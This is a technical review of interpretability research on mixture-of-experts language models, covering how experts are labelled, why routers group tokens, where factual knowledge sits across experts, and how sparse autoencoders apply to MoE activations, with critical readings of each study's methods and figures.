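A label can describe the text an expert receives and still be wrong about what the expert does with it. Herbst and colleagues checked this with direct logit attribution, which measures how much one component raised the score of one token. Updates to the residual stream simply add up, but the model normalises the sum before the unembedding. Normalisation isn't linear, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the final state. The contribution of an update v to the score of token t is then

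A(v → t) = LN(v) · u_t

where LN is the approximated normalisation and u_t is the unembedding column for t. If the normalised update is (2, −1) and the column for a closing brace is (1.5, 0.5), the expert adds 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the brace's score.

The researchers picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the expert's label alone, which the researchers checked by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert was either the top contributor to the target or among the top eight in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time.

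These two results are weaker than they look. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score is in the top eight. A random router would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time, so 80% is not evidence of selectivity. Better evidence comes from the cases where the expert was the top contributor, and from how consistently the router selected it on matching sentences.

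Direct logit attribution also ignores what later layers do with the expert's update, and it doesn't show how the model would behave without the expert. The test sentences show that text fitting the label activates the expert, but they don't rule out that much other text activates it too.

That gap matters because the labels come from extreme examples. Two million tokens make 62,500 sequences, and each label is based on the top 40, less than 0.1% of them. An average OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of those tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on sequences from the same top 40, so a high F1 is weak evidence of what the expert does with most of the tokens it processes.

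One of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels shows how hard it can be to identify a single task for an expert. The label for an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE was about completing abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and added the colon after a drive letter. Herbst and colleagues say the label failed because the labelling model focused on the most frequent case. These completions could be counted as one task, continuing a string from its first letter or two, or as several unrelated tasks.

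They also measured specialisation without labels. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and scored, from 0 to 1, how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the layer's average. The LaTeX expert was far more specialised in the tokens it promotes than in the tokens it receives. As the clusters became finer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.35 for the tokens it promotes, but only from 0.01 to 0.07 for those it receives. An expert for fragments of Asian and African names was more specialised in the tokens it receives, with scores of up to 0.19 for those and up to 0.13 for the tokens it promotes.

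Dividing categories into smaller ones can never lower this measure, so the scores would tend to rise at finer resolutions whatever the experts did. Herbst and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains, but the contrast between input and output is more informative.

### Several unrelated functions in one expert

Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more fine-grained topics, constructions and patterns than a layer has experts. They call these micro-domains. Each expert must handle many of them, and researchers disagree about whether the micro-domains that share an expert are related. Lasy and colleagues propose that they are mostly unrelated, which they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis.

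They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated subjects. First, features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, as in the toy models of superposition, so it helps to send, say, injuries and electronic components to the same expert. Second, load balancing over small batches makes the router spread each subject over many experts, which may also mix subjects within each one. The first reason conflicts with part of the earlier argument that experts need less superposition, which assumed that the router groups related tokens. If it groups unrelated ones, features stay sparse within each expert and the incentive for superposition remains.

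To test the hypothesis, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For each expert, they fitted a classifier that predicts from the active features whether the router will select it. In layer 11 of OLMoE the classifiers had a mean F1 of 0.74. The scores for gpt-oss-20b varied widely between layers:

| Predictor of expert choice, gpt-oss-20b | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
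|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Largest residual-stream coordinates | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

SAE features predict routing poorly in layers 4 and 16. In layer 16, the SAE fails to reconstruct 19% of the variance in the activations, more than in any other layer tested, and the raw coordinates predict routing better than the features do. Lasy and colleagues suspect that poor reconstruction is the cause, but it can't explain layer 4, where the SAE misses only 4% of the variance. In layer 4, the current and previous tokens predict the route almost as well as the SAE features do, which fits the view that early routing depends mostly on nearby words. The SAEs also read the residual stream before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the features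 lack whatever attention adds.

Predicting the route doesn't show whether the features behind it are related. For that, Lasy and colleagues needed to know which features cause the router to select an expert. They defined an expert's margin as its router logit minus the score it has to beat to be selected. With logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and two experts selected, expert 2 has a margin of 0.1 and expert 3 a margin of −0.1. The estimated effect of feature f on the margin m_i is

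c = z_f d_f · ∇m_i

where z_f is the feature's activation, d_f its direction and ∇m_i the gradient of the margin. They ranked features by how much more they supported an expert on tokens that went to it than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to one expert at most.

Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Random assignment would give 16.6, and they argue that an expert with a single coherent domain should have 1. Both averages are closer to the random figure, though 1 is a strict benchmark because medicine alone might span separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. The clusters also reflect how the features read to a person, and Lasy and colleagues raise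 the possibility that two features with unrelated descriptions may need the same operation from the expert.

They then had a language model write a longer description of each expert from 45 features. For one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. They tested each description on 15 passages containing tokens that went to the expert and 85 passages with none, and didn't restrict the test to the expert's strongest outputs. They also tested labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues.

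| Mean F1 in the stricter test | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from SAE features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token lookup | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 in this test, compared with 0.67 in the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used. For 19% of OLMoE experts, the labels made with their method were so narrow that they scored zero. The comparison isn't entirely fair to those labels, because they describe where an expert's output is strong, not when the router selects it. A description that lists many patterns also has more chances to match. Even so, the drop suggests that a label can fit an expert's strongest outputs but miss most of the text the expert processes. The longer descriptions are also far from complete, and on gpt-oss-20b, about half of the language model's matches between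 passages and these descriptions were wrong.

Making experts much smaller doesn't necessarily give each one a clear subject. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies experts so small that each can write along just one direction, and classifies only 15% of them as specialists in a single category, such as time, geography or finance.

### Why similar hidden states take similar routes

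Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router itself. It multiplies each token's hidden state h, the normalised residual-stream vector that it reads, by a matrix P to get the logits. The logits of two tokens therefore differ by P(h₁ − h₂), and a matrix can stretch a vector by no more than a fixed factor, written ‖P‖:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

If the factor is 0.5 and the hidden states are 0.2 apart, the logits are at most 0.1 apart. Similar hidden states must therefore get similar logits, although a difference of 0.1 can still change which expert is selected when two experts have nearly equal logits. The paper also proves a tighter bound that depends mainly on the directions in which real hidden states vary most.

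Tokens can use similar experts even when their hidden states differ. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions and its router outputs 64 logits, so at least 1,984 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on the route. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its measurements support only sufficiency. In the middle layer of each of five models, tokens with close hidden states had close logits, but so did some tokens with distant hidden states.

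Whole passages showed a similar pattern. Among 100 passages from the web and 100 about mathematics, pairs from different sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same source. This difference is enough to make experts look like subject specialists in a count, even if the router has no special sensitivity to subjects.

They also show why load balancing may weaken specialisation. Suppose every hidden state is a shared vector μ plus a part that varies between tokens, and P is the router's weight matrix. In a simplified model, the balancing loss is near its minimum only if Pμ adds roughly the same amount to every expert's logit, which leaves the softmax output nearly unchanged. The router therefore learns to ignore what tokens have in common. The router suppressed the shared direction in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without an extra loss. But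 Trinity-Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, so the balancing method may not explain the difference.

Routes can be hard to interpret even when we know why they are similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems by 60 language models and recorded which experts three MoE models used to process each solution. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to two different problems. The choice of experts therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. This is hard to explain if experts specialise in mathematical topics, but it is consistent with routing by many narrow features, some of which would concern style and formatting.

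A model can also use different experts once it starts generating text. The late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to process a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but different ones to generate an answer to the question. The researchers suspect that late hidden states reflect the upcoming output, which begins in much the same way for every prompt. A label based on an expert's behaviour on ordinary text may therefore poorly describe what it does during generation.

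### One expert for LaTeX brackets and French articles

Suppose a researcher finds an expert that runs on the French articles "le" and "la" and just before closing brackets in LaTeX. Each account explains this combination differently and leads to a different check.

| Account | Why both go to this expert | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | They share a source, such as French mathematics papers | The expert also receives most other words in those papers |
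| Word or syntax | The router responds to the tokens themselves | "La" in a Spanish sentence goes there too |
| Task | Both narrow the next token to what earlier text permits | The same neurons in the expert serve both cases |
| Unrelated functions | The two rarely occur together, so sharing costs little | Different neurons serve each case |
| Geometry | Their hidden states agree in the directions the router reads | Changing only those directions brings other tokens there |

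The task explanation is more plausible than it may seem. An open bracket requires a closing one, and "la" requires a feminine singular noun, so in both cases an earlier token restricts what can come later. If the same neurons enforce both requirements, the model has a single function that a person would see as two.

Labelling methods could give different answers for the same expert. Suppose 90% of an expert's tokens are French, but its output vectors have larger norms on LaTeX, so LaTeX fills the top 40 sequences. The method of Herbst and colleagues would label the expert a LaTeX bracket closer, and that label could score a perfect F1. On a random sample of the expert's tokens, the same label would fit at most one token in ten, for an F1 of at most 0.18. A description based on SAE features would probably list French and LaTeX as unrelated patterns, even if the same neurons handled both, because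 this method doesn't examine the neurons either.

Several of the accounts can be true of the same expert. The geometric argument is compatible with all the others, because it explains why tokens go to the same expert but leaves open what their hidden states represent. An expert can favour a subject on average because many of its narrow features are common in that subject. It can also do one recognisable task where its output is strongest and several other things elsewhere. But an expert can't have both a single role and several unrelated ones. For most experts in the models tested, the evidence favours several, at least when a person judges what counts as related. A label is therefore useful for finding where a function might be, but not for predicting what else would change if someone removed the expert.

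### Whether to expect an uncertainty expert

An expert that tracks or controls the model's own confidence would be convenient to monitor. If experts specialise by subject, there is little reason to expect one, since a model can be unsure about any subject. If they specialise by word, we would expect an expert for words such as "perhaps", and Herbst and colleagues found such experts. Their labels include "phrases expressing potentiality, future likelihood, or conditional outcomes" in layer 7 of OLMoE and adverbs of probability and frequency in layer 15 of ERNIE. These labels describe hedging in the text rather than the model's own confidence, since a model can be almost certain that the next word is "perhaps".

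The task account gives the most reason to expect an expert that makes predictions less certain, because doing so is an operation like any other. But the labelling pipeline could easily miss such an expert. Its labels are based partly on the three tokens that an expert promotes most, and if an expert spreads probability over thousands of words, those three might not reveal what it does. Direct logit attribution to a single target word would have the same problem. The published ERNIE labels also appear to cover only the model's 64 routed experts, and a mechanism used for every token may be more likely to be in one of its two shared experts.

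If experts combine unrelated functions, a confidence mechanism would probably share its expert with several other mechanisms, and might also be present in more than one expert. It would then make sense to target neurons or features inside experts, because switching off a whole expert would disrupt its other functions too. According to the geometric argument, a confidence signal in the residual stream affects routing only if it lies along directions the router uses. Routing could still carry some information about whether an answer is false, even if no expert is devoted to uncertainty.

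## Where factual knowledge is stored, and how far it is spread

Facts are easier to trace through a model than confidence, because the researcher knows which word the model should produce. After "The capital of Canada is the city of", the right word is "Ottawa", and researchers can measure how much each part of the network raises its probability. In dense models, they have consistently traced facts to the feed-forward layers. In an MoE model, a fact might be stored in a few experts, so that removing them removes the fact, or it might be spread so widely that it doesn't depend on any small set of experts. Two recent studies of OLMoE seem to disagree about what such spreading means. One describes MoE knowledge as distributed and robust, while the other describes MoE representations as redundant but fragile.

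### Tracing a fact to neurons

The output of a dense feed-forward layer, W_down h, is a sum with one term per neuron:

W_down h = Σ m_j v_j

Here m_j is the activation of neuron j, and v_j is the matching column of W_down. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds its fixed vector v_j, scaled by m_j, to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to mentions of Canada might add a vector that raises the score of "Ottawa". Researchers therefore often describe these layers as key-value memories, with the pattern as the key and the vector as the value.

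It isn't settled where dense models store facts, either. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) note in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* that methods for locating facts in dense models often have low precision, and that the circuits involved typically extend over many layers. Attribution can rank neurons by their contribution to an answer, but the fact may not be stored only in the high-ranking neurons.

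In an MoE model, a neuron's contribution also depends on the router's choice of experts and on the gate weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, a different group from the two Wang papers on specialisation, include both effects in their importance score:

I(v) = log p(w | x + g m v) − log p(w | x)

- w is the correct answer, such as "Ottawa".
- x is the residual stream before the neuron's contribution.
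- v is the neuron's column in its expert's output matrix, and m is its activation.
- g is the gate weight of the neuron's expert, which is zero if the router didn't select it.
- p(w | x) is the probability of w when one applies the unembedding directly to x, as in the logit lens.

Wang and colleagues write the added term as a sum over the selected experts, but each neuron belongs to only one expert, so only one part of that sum applies to it.

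The gate weight can greatly change a neuron's importance. Suppose "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.2, and a neuron's vector times its activation would raise the word's score by 1.5 and leave other words' scores unchanged. Without a gate weight, the probability would rise to 0.53 and the importance would be 0.97. With a gate weight of 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.23 and the importance is 0.12. A ranking that ignored the gate weight would overrate strongly activated neurons in experts that barely affect the output.

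The score still does not count influence on the router. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a case where this matters. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE reduced the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and the model's performance on factual prompts by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought performance back to 85% of its original level. Much of the head's importance therefore came from its effect on routing, which adding the head's output to the residual stream would not reveal.

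### OLMoE and OLMo-7B during training

Wang and colleagues applied the score to checkpoints spanning 1.2 million training steps of OLMoE-1B-7B and 600,000 steps of the dense OLMo-7B. They used 906 subject-object pairs from 12 relations, including country and capital, fruit and inside colour, and word and first letter. Their performance measure was HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the right word is among the model's ten most probable.

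The study first found that the most important neurons change less during training in OLMoE than in OLMo-7B. It took the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest scores at each checkpoint and compared them with the top 1% at the next. The overlap, counted as neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either, averaged 25.3% in OLMoE between steps 100,000 and 600,000, and 6.1% in OLMo-7B. About 40% of OLMoE's top neurons therefore stayed in the top 1% from one checkpoint to the next, compared with fewer than 12% of OLMo-7B's. The overlap in OLMoE reached 44.2% by the end of training, while in OLMo-7B it had fallen to 4.9% by step 600,000. The overlap for attention was also higher in OLMoE, with a final value of 57.7%, compared with 15.1% in OLMo-7B.

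Increases in importance were also more concentrated in OLMoE. The 1% of neurons that gained most between checkpoints accounted for 48.9% of all gains, compared with 26.4% in OLMo-7B. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because on any one token, seven-eighths of OLMoE's expert neurons don't run and score exactly zero. This means 1% of all its neurons is 8% of those that can score, and the top 8% of a group naturally holds a larger share than the top 1%. Combining many prompts reduces the problem, because different prompts use different experts, but probably doesn't remove it. The overlap result is more reliable, because even if the router chose exactly the same experts at both checkpoints, chance would produce an overlap of only about 4%.

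The relative importance of layers also stabilized earlier in OLMoE than in OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues averaged the importance scores in each layer and correlated these averages between checkpoints. From step 10,000 to step 600,000, the average correlation for feed-forward layers was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.54 in OLMo-7B. For attention layers, it was 0.97 and 0.49.

A second measure makes the gap look larger. It divides the variation in each layer's importance over time by the layer's mean importance, and gives 0.37 for OLMoE's feed-forward layers and 5.01 for OLMo-7B's. Unlike the correlations, this ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. A layer with importances of 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 at four checkpoints would have a ratio of about 5, although it never contributed much.

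To test robustness, Wang and colleagues masked the components with the highest scores and measured the relative fall in HIT@10:

| What they masked | Fall in OLMoE-1B-7B | Fall in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| The ten most important attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| The top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

They conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge over many components, whereas OLMo-7B concentrates it in a few. The attention result is striking because ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's 256 but only 1% of OLMo-7B's 1,024. It is also puzzling because attention has the same form in both architectures. If routing causes the difference, it must do so indirectly, by changing what attention learns when the surrounding layers contain experts.

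For the feed-forward neurons, the size of the intervention is unclear because Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they chose neurons separately for each prompt or used one set for all prompts. They masked 1% of OLMoE's neurons, or about 10,500. If they chose them separately for each prompt, they removed about 8% of the neurons that ran. If they used one set, many of the masked neurons belonged to experts that weren't running anyway, which would make OLMoE look more robust than it is.

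### How far the comparison can be trusted

OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on about 2.5 trillion. This difference matters little for the stability results up to step 600,000, because both models processed about 4.2 million tokens per step. It matters more for the masking results, which are averages over checkpoints. Masking attention heads in OLMoE did less damage as training went on, so its extra 600,000 steps may have lowered its average damage.

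OLMoE's fewer active parameters (1.3 billion against roughly 7 billion) and fewer layers are harder to correct for. Wang and colleagues didn't include a dense model with about 1.3 billion parameters, and a small, shallow dense model might be just as stable. Their study therefore doesn't establish that routing causes the difference they found between the two models.

The training data differed too, with more code and mathematics in OLMoE's. Using OLMo 2, a later dense family, for the comparison could remove most of that confound. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) states that OLMo 2 used the same data as OLMoE in its main pre-training stage. Its 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, also much closer to OLMoE's total.

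### Shared experts, routed experts and removal

Li and colleagues studied more models, but only after training. They compared three MoE models (Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral) with three dense ones (Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B), using the same 12 relations. They divided the total contribution of the feed-forward layers by the number of layers, and report that MoE models gain more per layer. OLMoE gains 0.311 per layer and Llama-7B gains 0.161. But OLMoE's total contribution, 4.98, is the lowest of the six, and its per-layer gain is the highest only because it has 16 layers. Mistral-7B and Mixtral, which have 32 layers each, gain almost the same amount per layer, 0.211 and 0.212.

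Mistral-7B and Mixtral give better evidence that a dense finding carries over. The feed-forward contribution peaked on average 83.2% of the way through Mistral-7B and 83.3% of the way through Mixtral, so replacing each layer's feed-forward network with eight experts apparently did not move the peak. But Li and colleagues also suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of Mistral's weights. If so, the match may be partly due to that shared starting point. The score also favours late layers, whose outputs the unembedding can read directly, so it could miss earlier layers that prepare the answer.

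Qwen1.5-MoE has a shared expert in each layer and runs four of 60 routed experts per token. Li and colleagues switched off different combinations in all layers:

| Experts left running | HIT@10 |
|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 0.03 |
| Highest-ranked routed expert only | 0.00 |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 0.04 |
| Shared expert and highest-ranked routed expert | 0.82 |
| Shared expert and two highest-ranked routed experts | 0.83 |
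| All selected experts | 0.85 |

They propose that the shared expert does the basic work, such as recognising that "Canada" is a country, and routed experts refine it to "Ottawa". The ablation shows that the model needs both the shared expert and the router's first choice, but not that shared and routed experts divide the work this way. Removing either from every layer could disrupt the whole computation, including parts unrelated to facts.

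In Qwen1.5-MoE, their neuron scores placed about 75% of the 100 most important neurons in shared experts, even though shared and routed experts run equal numbers of neurons per token, 5,632 each. A search limited to routed experts would therefore miss much of the mechanism for recalling a fact. Although the shared expert runs on every token, its most important neurons were specific to a relation, and the overlap between relations such as capitals and languages was typically below 5%. Under the proposed division of labour, one would expect the same shared neurons to serve many relations.

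Li and colleagues then blocked the ten highest-ranked routed experts for each relation. They report mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a right answer ranked second counts as 0.5. The averages below are calculated from their results, with the 12 relations weighted equally.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts as a share of all routed experts | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
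| Average MRR before and after blocking | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |

The abstract reports a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the tables show MRR for capitals falling to 0.76, a drop of 24%. Disabling about 1% of OLMoE's experts still cut its average score by about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that MoE models in general spread facts too widely for a small removal to matter. Mixtral lost the largest share of its experts, yet its performance fell least, perhaps because experts that began as copies can substitute for one another.

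Li and colleagues attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's advantage over OLMoE to its greater depth and its shared experts. The models also differ in the number of active experts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Li and colleagues also don't compare the damage with the effect of blocking ten random experts, so some of it may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of particular facts.

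### Facts that depend on a few experts

An average over many facts can hide individual facts that depend on very few experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes how an MoE model could store facts this way, with key-value associations held in sparse, task-specific circuits.

Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts tied to individual facts in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B by asking each question in many languages. A model often answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, so they searched for experts with higher gate weights when the answer was right. They excluded the first and last layers and any expert that ranked highly for many questions. They then switched off the remaining experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked again. In over 40% of cases, the model no longer answered correctly.

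Bandarkar and colleagues nevertheless describe MoE knowledge as redundant and highly dispersed, because most answers survived. Their questions also make localised knowledge easier to find, because the method works only for facts a model knows in some languages but not others. They argue that such knowledge is brittle enough to sit in a small number of components. Facts a model knows in every language may be stored more redundantly, but the method can't test them.

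Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, found that how far factual knowledge is spread also depends on the model. They added noise to the subject's name, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and then restored parts of the original computation at the last position in the prompt. In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the contribution of expert 69 alone recovered on average 51.4% of what restoring the whole MoE layer recovered. In layer 19 of Mixtral, restoring the leading candidate expert recovered less than restoring the other active expert, but restoring the pair chosen by the router recovered more than restoring other pairs.

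Lu and colleagues point out that the experiment does not show where the facts are stored. Expert 69 could store the answers or amplify answers that earlier layers had retrieved. They also did not test a dense model, so the comparison is between two MoE models that differ in many ways.

### Running all 64 experts on an average token

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, studied moral content instead of facts. The material was 240 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and a similar one without, for example about sheltering someone in a storm and giving directions to someone in a new city. For each sentence, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors that enter the MoE layer over all the tokens, bypassed the router, and ran every expert on this average:

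h̄ = (1/s) Σ h_t, o_e = E_e(h̄) for all 64 experts

where s is the number of tokens and h_t is the input to the MoE layer at token t. A separate linear probe then tried to tell moral from neutral sentences using each expert's output o_e.

Of the 1,024 probes (one for each expert in each of OLMoE's 16 layers), 1,020 were more than 75% accurate. In layer 14, the average accuracy was 93.0%, and the least accurate probe reached 84.4%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that every expert encodes moral content and that no expert specialises in it.

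Bypassing the router weakens this conclusion considerably. In normal use, 56 of the 64 experts don't run on a given token, so the model can't use what they would have output as a backup. The average h̄ is also an artificial input. Experts are nonlinear, so running one on an average gives a different result from averaging its outputs over the tokens.

A larger problem is that the moral content is already in the input, h̄. An expert can pass it on without having learned anything about morality, and even an expert with random weights would probably pass on much of it. Probing h̄ itself and an expert with random weights would show how much the trained experts add, but the paper reports neither test. Recalling a fact is different because the model's weights have to supply "Ottawa", which isn't in the prompt. High probe accuracy in every expert is therefore not evidence that every expert stores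 a copy of a fact.

The router results are also less clear than they seem. Reblitz-Richardson considers the router indifferent to moral content because no expert's average probability differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. But the largest difference exceeded the average probability per expert, which is only about 1.6% with 64 experts.

### Is the moral signal fragile?

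The fragility result comes from a different experiment, which used the model's normal routing. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the residual stream after each layer of OLMoE and of the dense OLMo 2 1B, which has the same width and number of layers. Without noise, the best probe in each model was 99.0% accurate. The critical noise was the smallest tested level at which accuracy fell below 60%. It averaged 0.92 in OLMoE and 3.81 in OLMo 2, a ratio of about 4.2, though one figure caption gives 5.1. The experiment tested only five noise levels, from 0.1 to 10, and three late layers with a critical noise of 10 contribute about half of OLMo 2's average.

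Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that an MoE layer averages its experts' outputs and so adds a much weaker signal to the residual stream. Across sentences, the output of OLMo 2's feed-forward layers varied 74 times as much as the output of OLMoE's MoE layers. However, the measurement took OLMo 2's output at a point where its size hardly matters. As Walsh and colleagues describe, OLMo 2 normalises this output before adding it:

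x_next = x + RMSNorm(FFN(x))

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, so a layer whose output is scaled up 74 times adds almost the same update to the residual stream. The ratio of 74 therefore doesn't measure how much more one layer adds than the other.

Averaging alone couldn't produce such a large gap. If eight expert outputs of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is only √8, or about 2.8, times shorter than each output. OLMoE's unrescaled gate weights can shrink the average further, but training could compensate by making the experts' outputs larger. Any dilution may therefore depend on OLMoE's gate rule rather than on sparse routing itself, and Reblitz-Richardson tested no other MoE model.

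The fourfold difference in critical noise is a separate measurement and could still be real, but its meaning depends on how large the residual stream's values are in each model, because both received noise of the same absolute size. If OLMoE's values are smaller, less noise will swamp them, even if the model represents moral content just as clearly. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that critical noise partly measures scale. OLMoE also normalises the residual stream before each layer, so a small but clean signal reaches the next layer at full strength.

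### Losing parts and adding noise

"Distributed and robust" and "redundant but fragile" can both be true because they describe responses to different kinds of damage. Suppose one neuron in a dense model adds 10 to the score of the right answer, while ten neurons in an MoE model add 0.1 each. Removing one neuron takes away the dense model's whole contribution but only a tenth of the MoE model's, so the MoE model is more robust to removal. It is more fragile under noise, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 is as large as its total contribution of 1 but small compared with the dense model's 10.

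It is unknown whether OLMoE works this way. Wang and colleagues removed components and measured factual recall, while Reblitz-Richardson added noise and measured how well a probe could read moral content. They also used different dense models. The evidence that removing components harms OLMoE less than OLMo-7B is reasonably strong for attention heads and less certain for feed-forward neurons. The evidence that OLMoE's representations are inherently more fragile is weaker, because the noise wasn't scaled to the signal.

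One experiment could test both claims on the same facts. It would remove the same fraction of the neurons that run on each prompt in OLMoE and in dense models matched to it on either active or total parameters. Separately, it would add noise in proportion to the size of the residual stream at each layer, and it would measure recall of the answer after each change. If OLMoE still withstood removal better but noise worse, its facts would be both widely spread and weakly represented. If the difference under noise disappeared, the reported fragility would have come from the size of the noise relative to the residual stream.

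## Learning features from mixture-of-experts activations

Neurons and experts are built into the architecture, and either can combine unrelated functions, so researchers often train a second network to find better units. This network learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, only a few of which are active on any token. Each direction is a candidate feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a single activation vector, a transcoder describes how a layer turns its input into its output, and a crosscoder describes the activations of two models. Routing affects these tools differently because it does not change the form of the residual stream but makes a layer's output change abruptly when the router selects different experts.

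### The residual stream needs no new method

An SAE converts a vector x into feature activations z and then rebuilds x from them:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂, so the learned directions have to describe many different vectors with only k terms each. The usual score is variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector.

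If two similar tokens are routed to different experts, their residual stream vectors may differ sharply. This isn't a problem for an SAE, which reconstructs each vector separately. *HobbyLM* (2026), which presents a small MoE model, reports that an ordinary SAE with 12,288 features and k = 32 explained 97.5% to 98.4% of the variance after layer 8. Its features included topics such as music, groups of synonyms such as "ignored" and "overlooked", and patterns such as "% off".

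Even a high score is weak evidence about the MoE layers, because the residual stream also carries the token's embedding and the updates from all earlier layers. If the latest MoE update makes up 2% of the variance, an SAE could fail to capture it and still explain up to 98% of the variance. Finding a feature in the stream, such as one for confidence, also doesn't show which experts produce it.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is the best source for comparing the two architectures. The team used the same procedure to train residual-stream SAEs on every layer of five dense and two MoE models.

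| Model | Architecture | Width of residual stream | SAE features | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | dense | 2,048 | 32K (16 × width) | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 4,096 | 64K (16 × width) | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | dense | 2,048 | 32K (16 × width) | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dense | 4,096 | 64K (16 × width) | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | 5,120 | 80K (16 × width) | 50 or 100 |
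| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32K (16 × width) | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 128K (64 × width) | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32K (16 × width) | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 128K (64 × width) | 100 |

The team reports that almost all the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead features (ones that never activate), so training seems to have gone normally on both architectures. But the wider SAEs confound a comparison, because a wider dictionary can split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Finer features in a 128K SAE therefore wouldn't show that the MoE model itself has finer features. The wider SAEs also use twice the k, so comparing the two SAEs of one MoE model doesn't isolate the effect of width.

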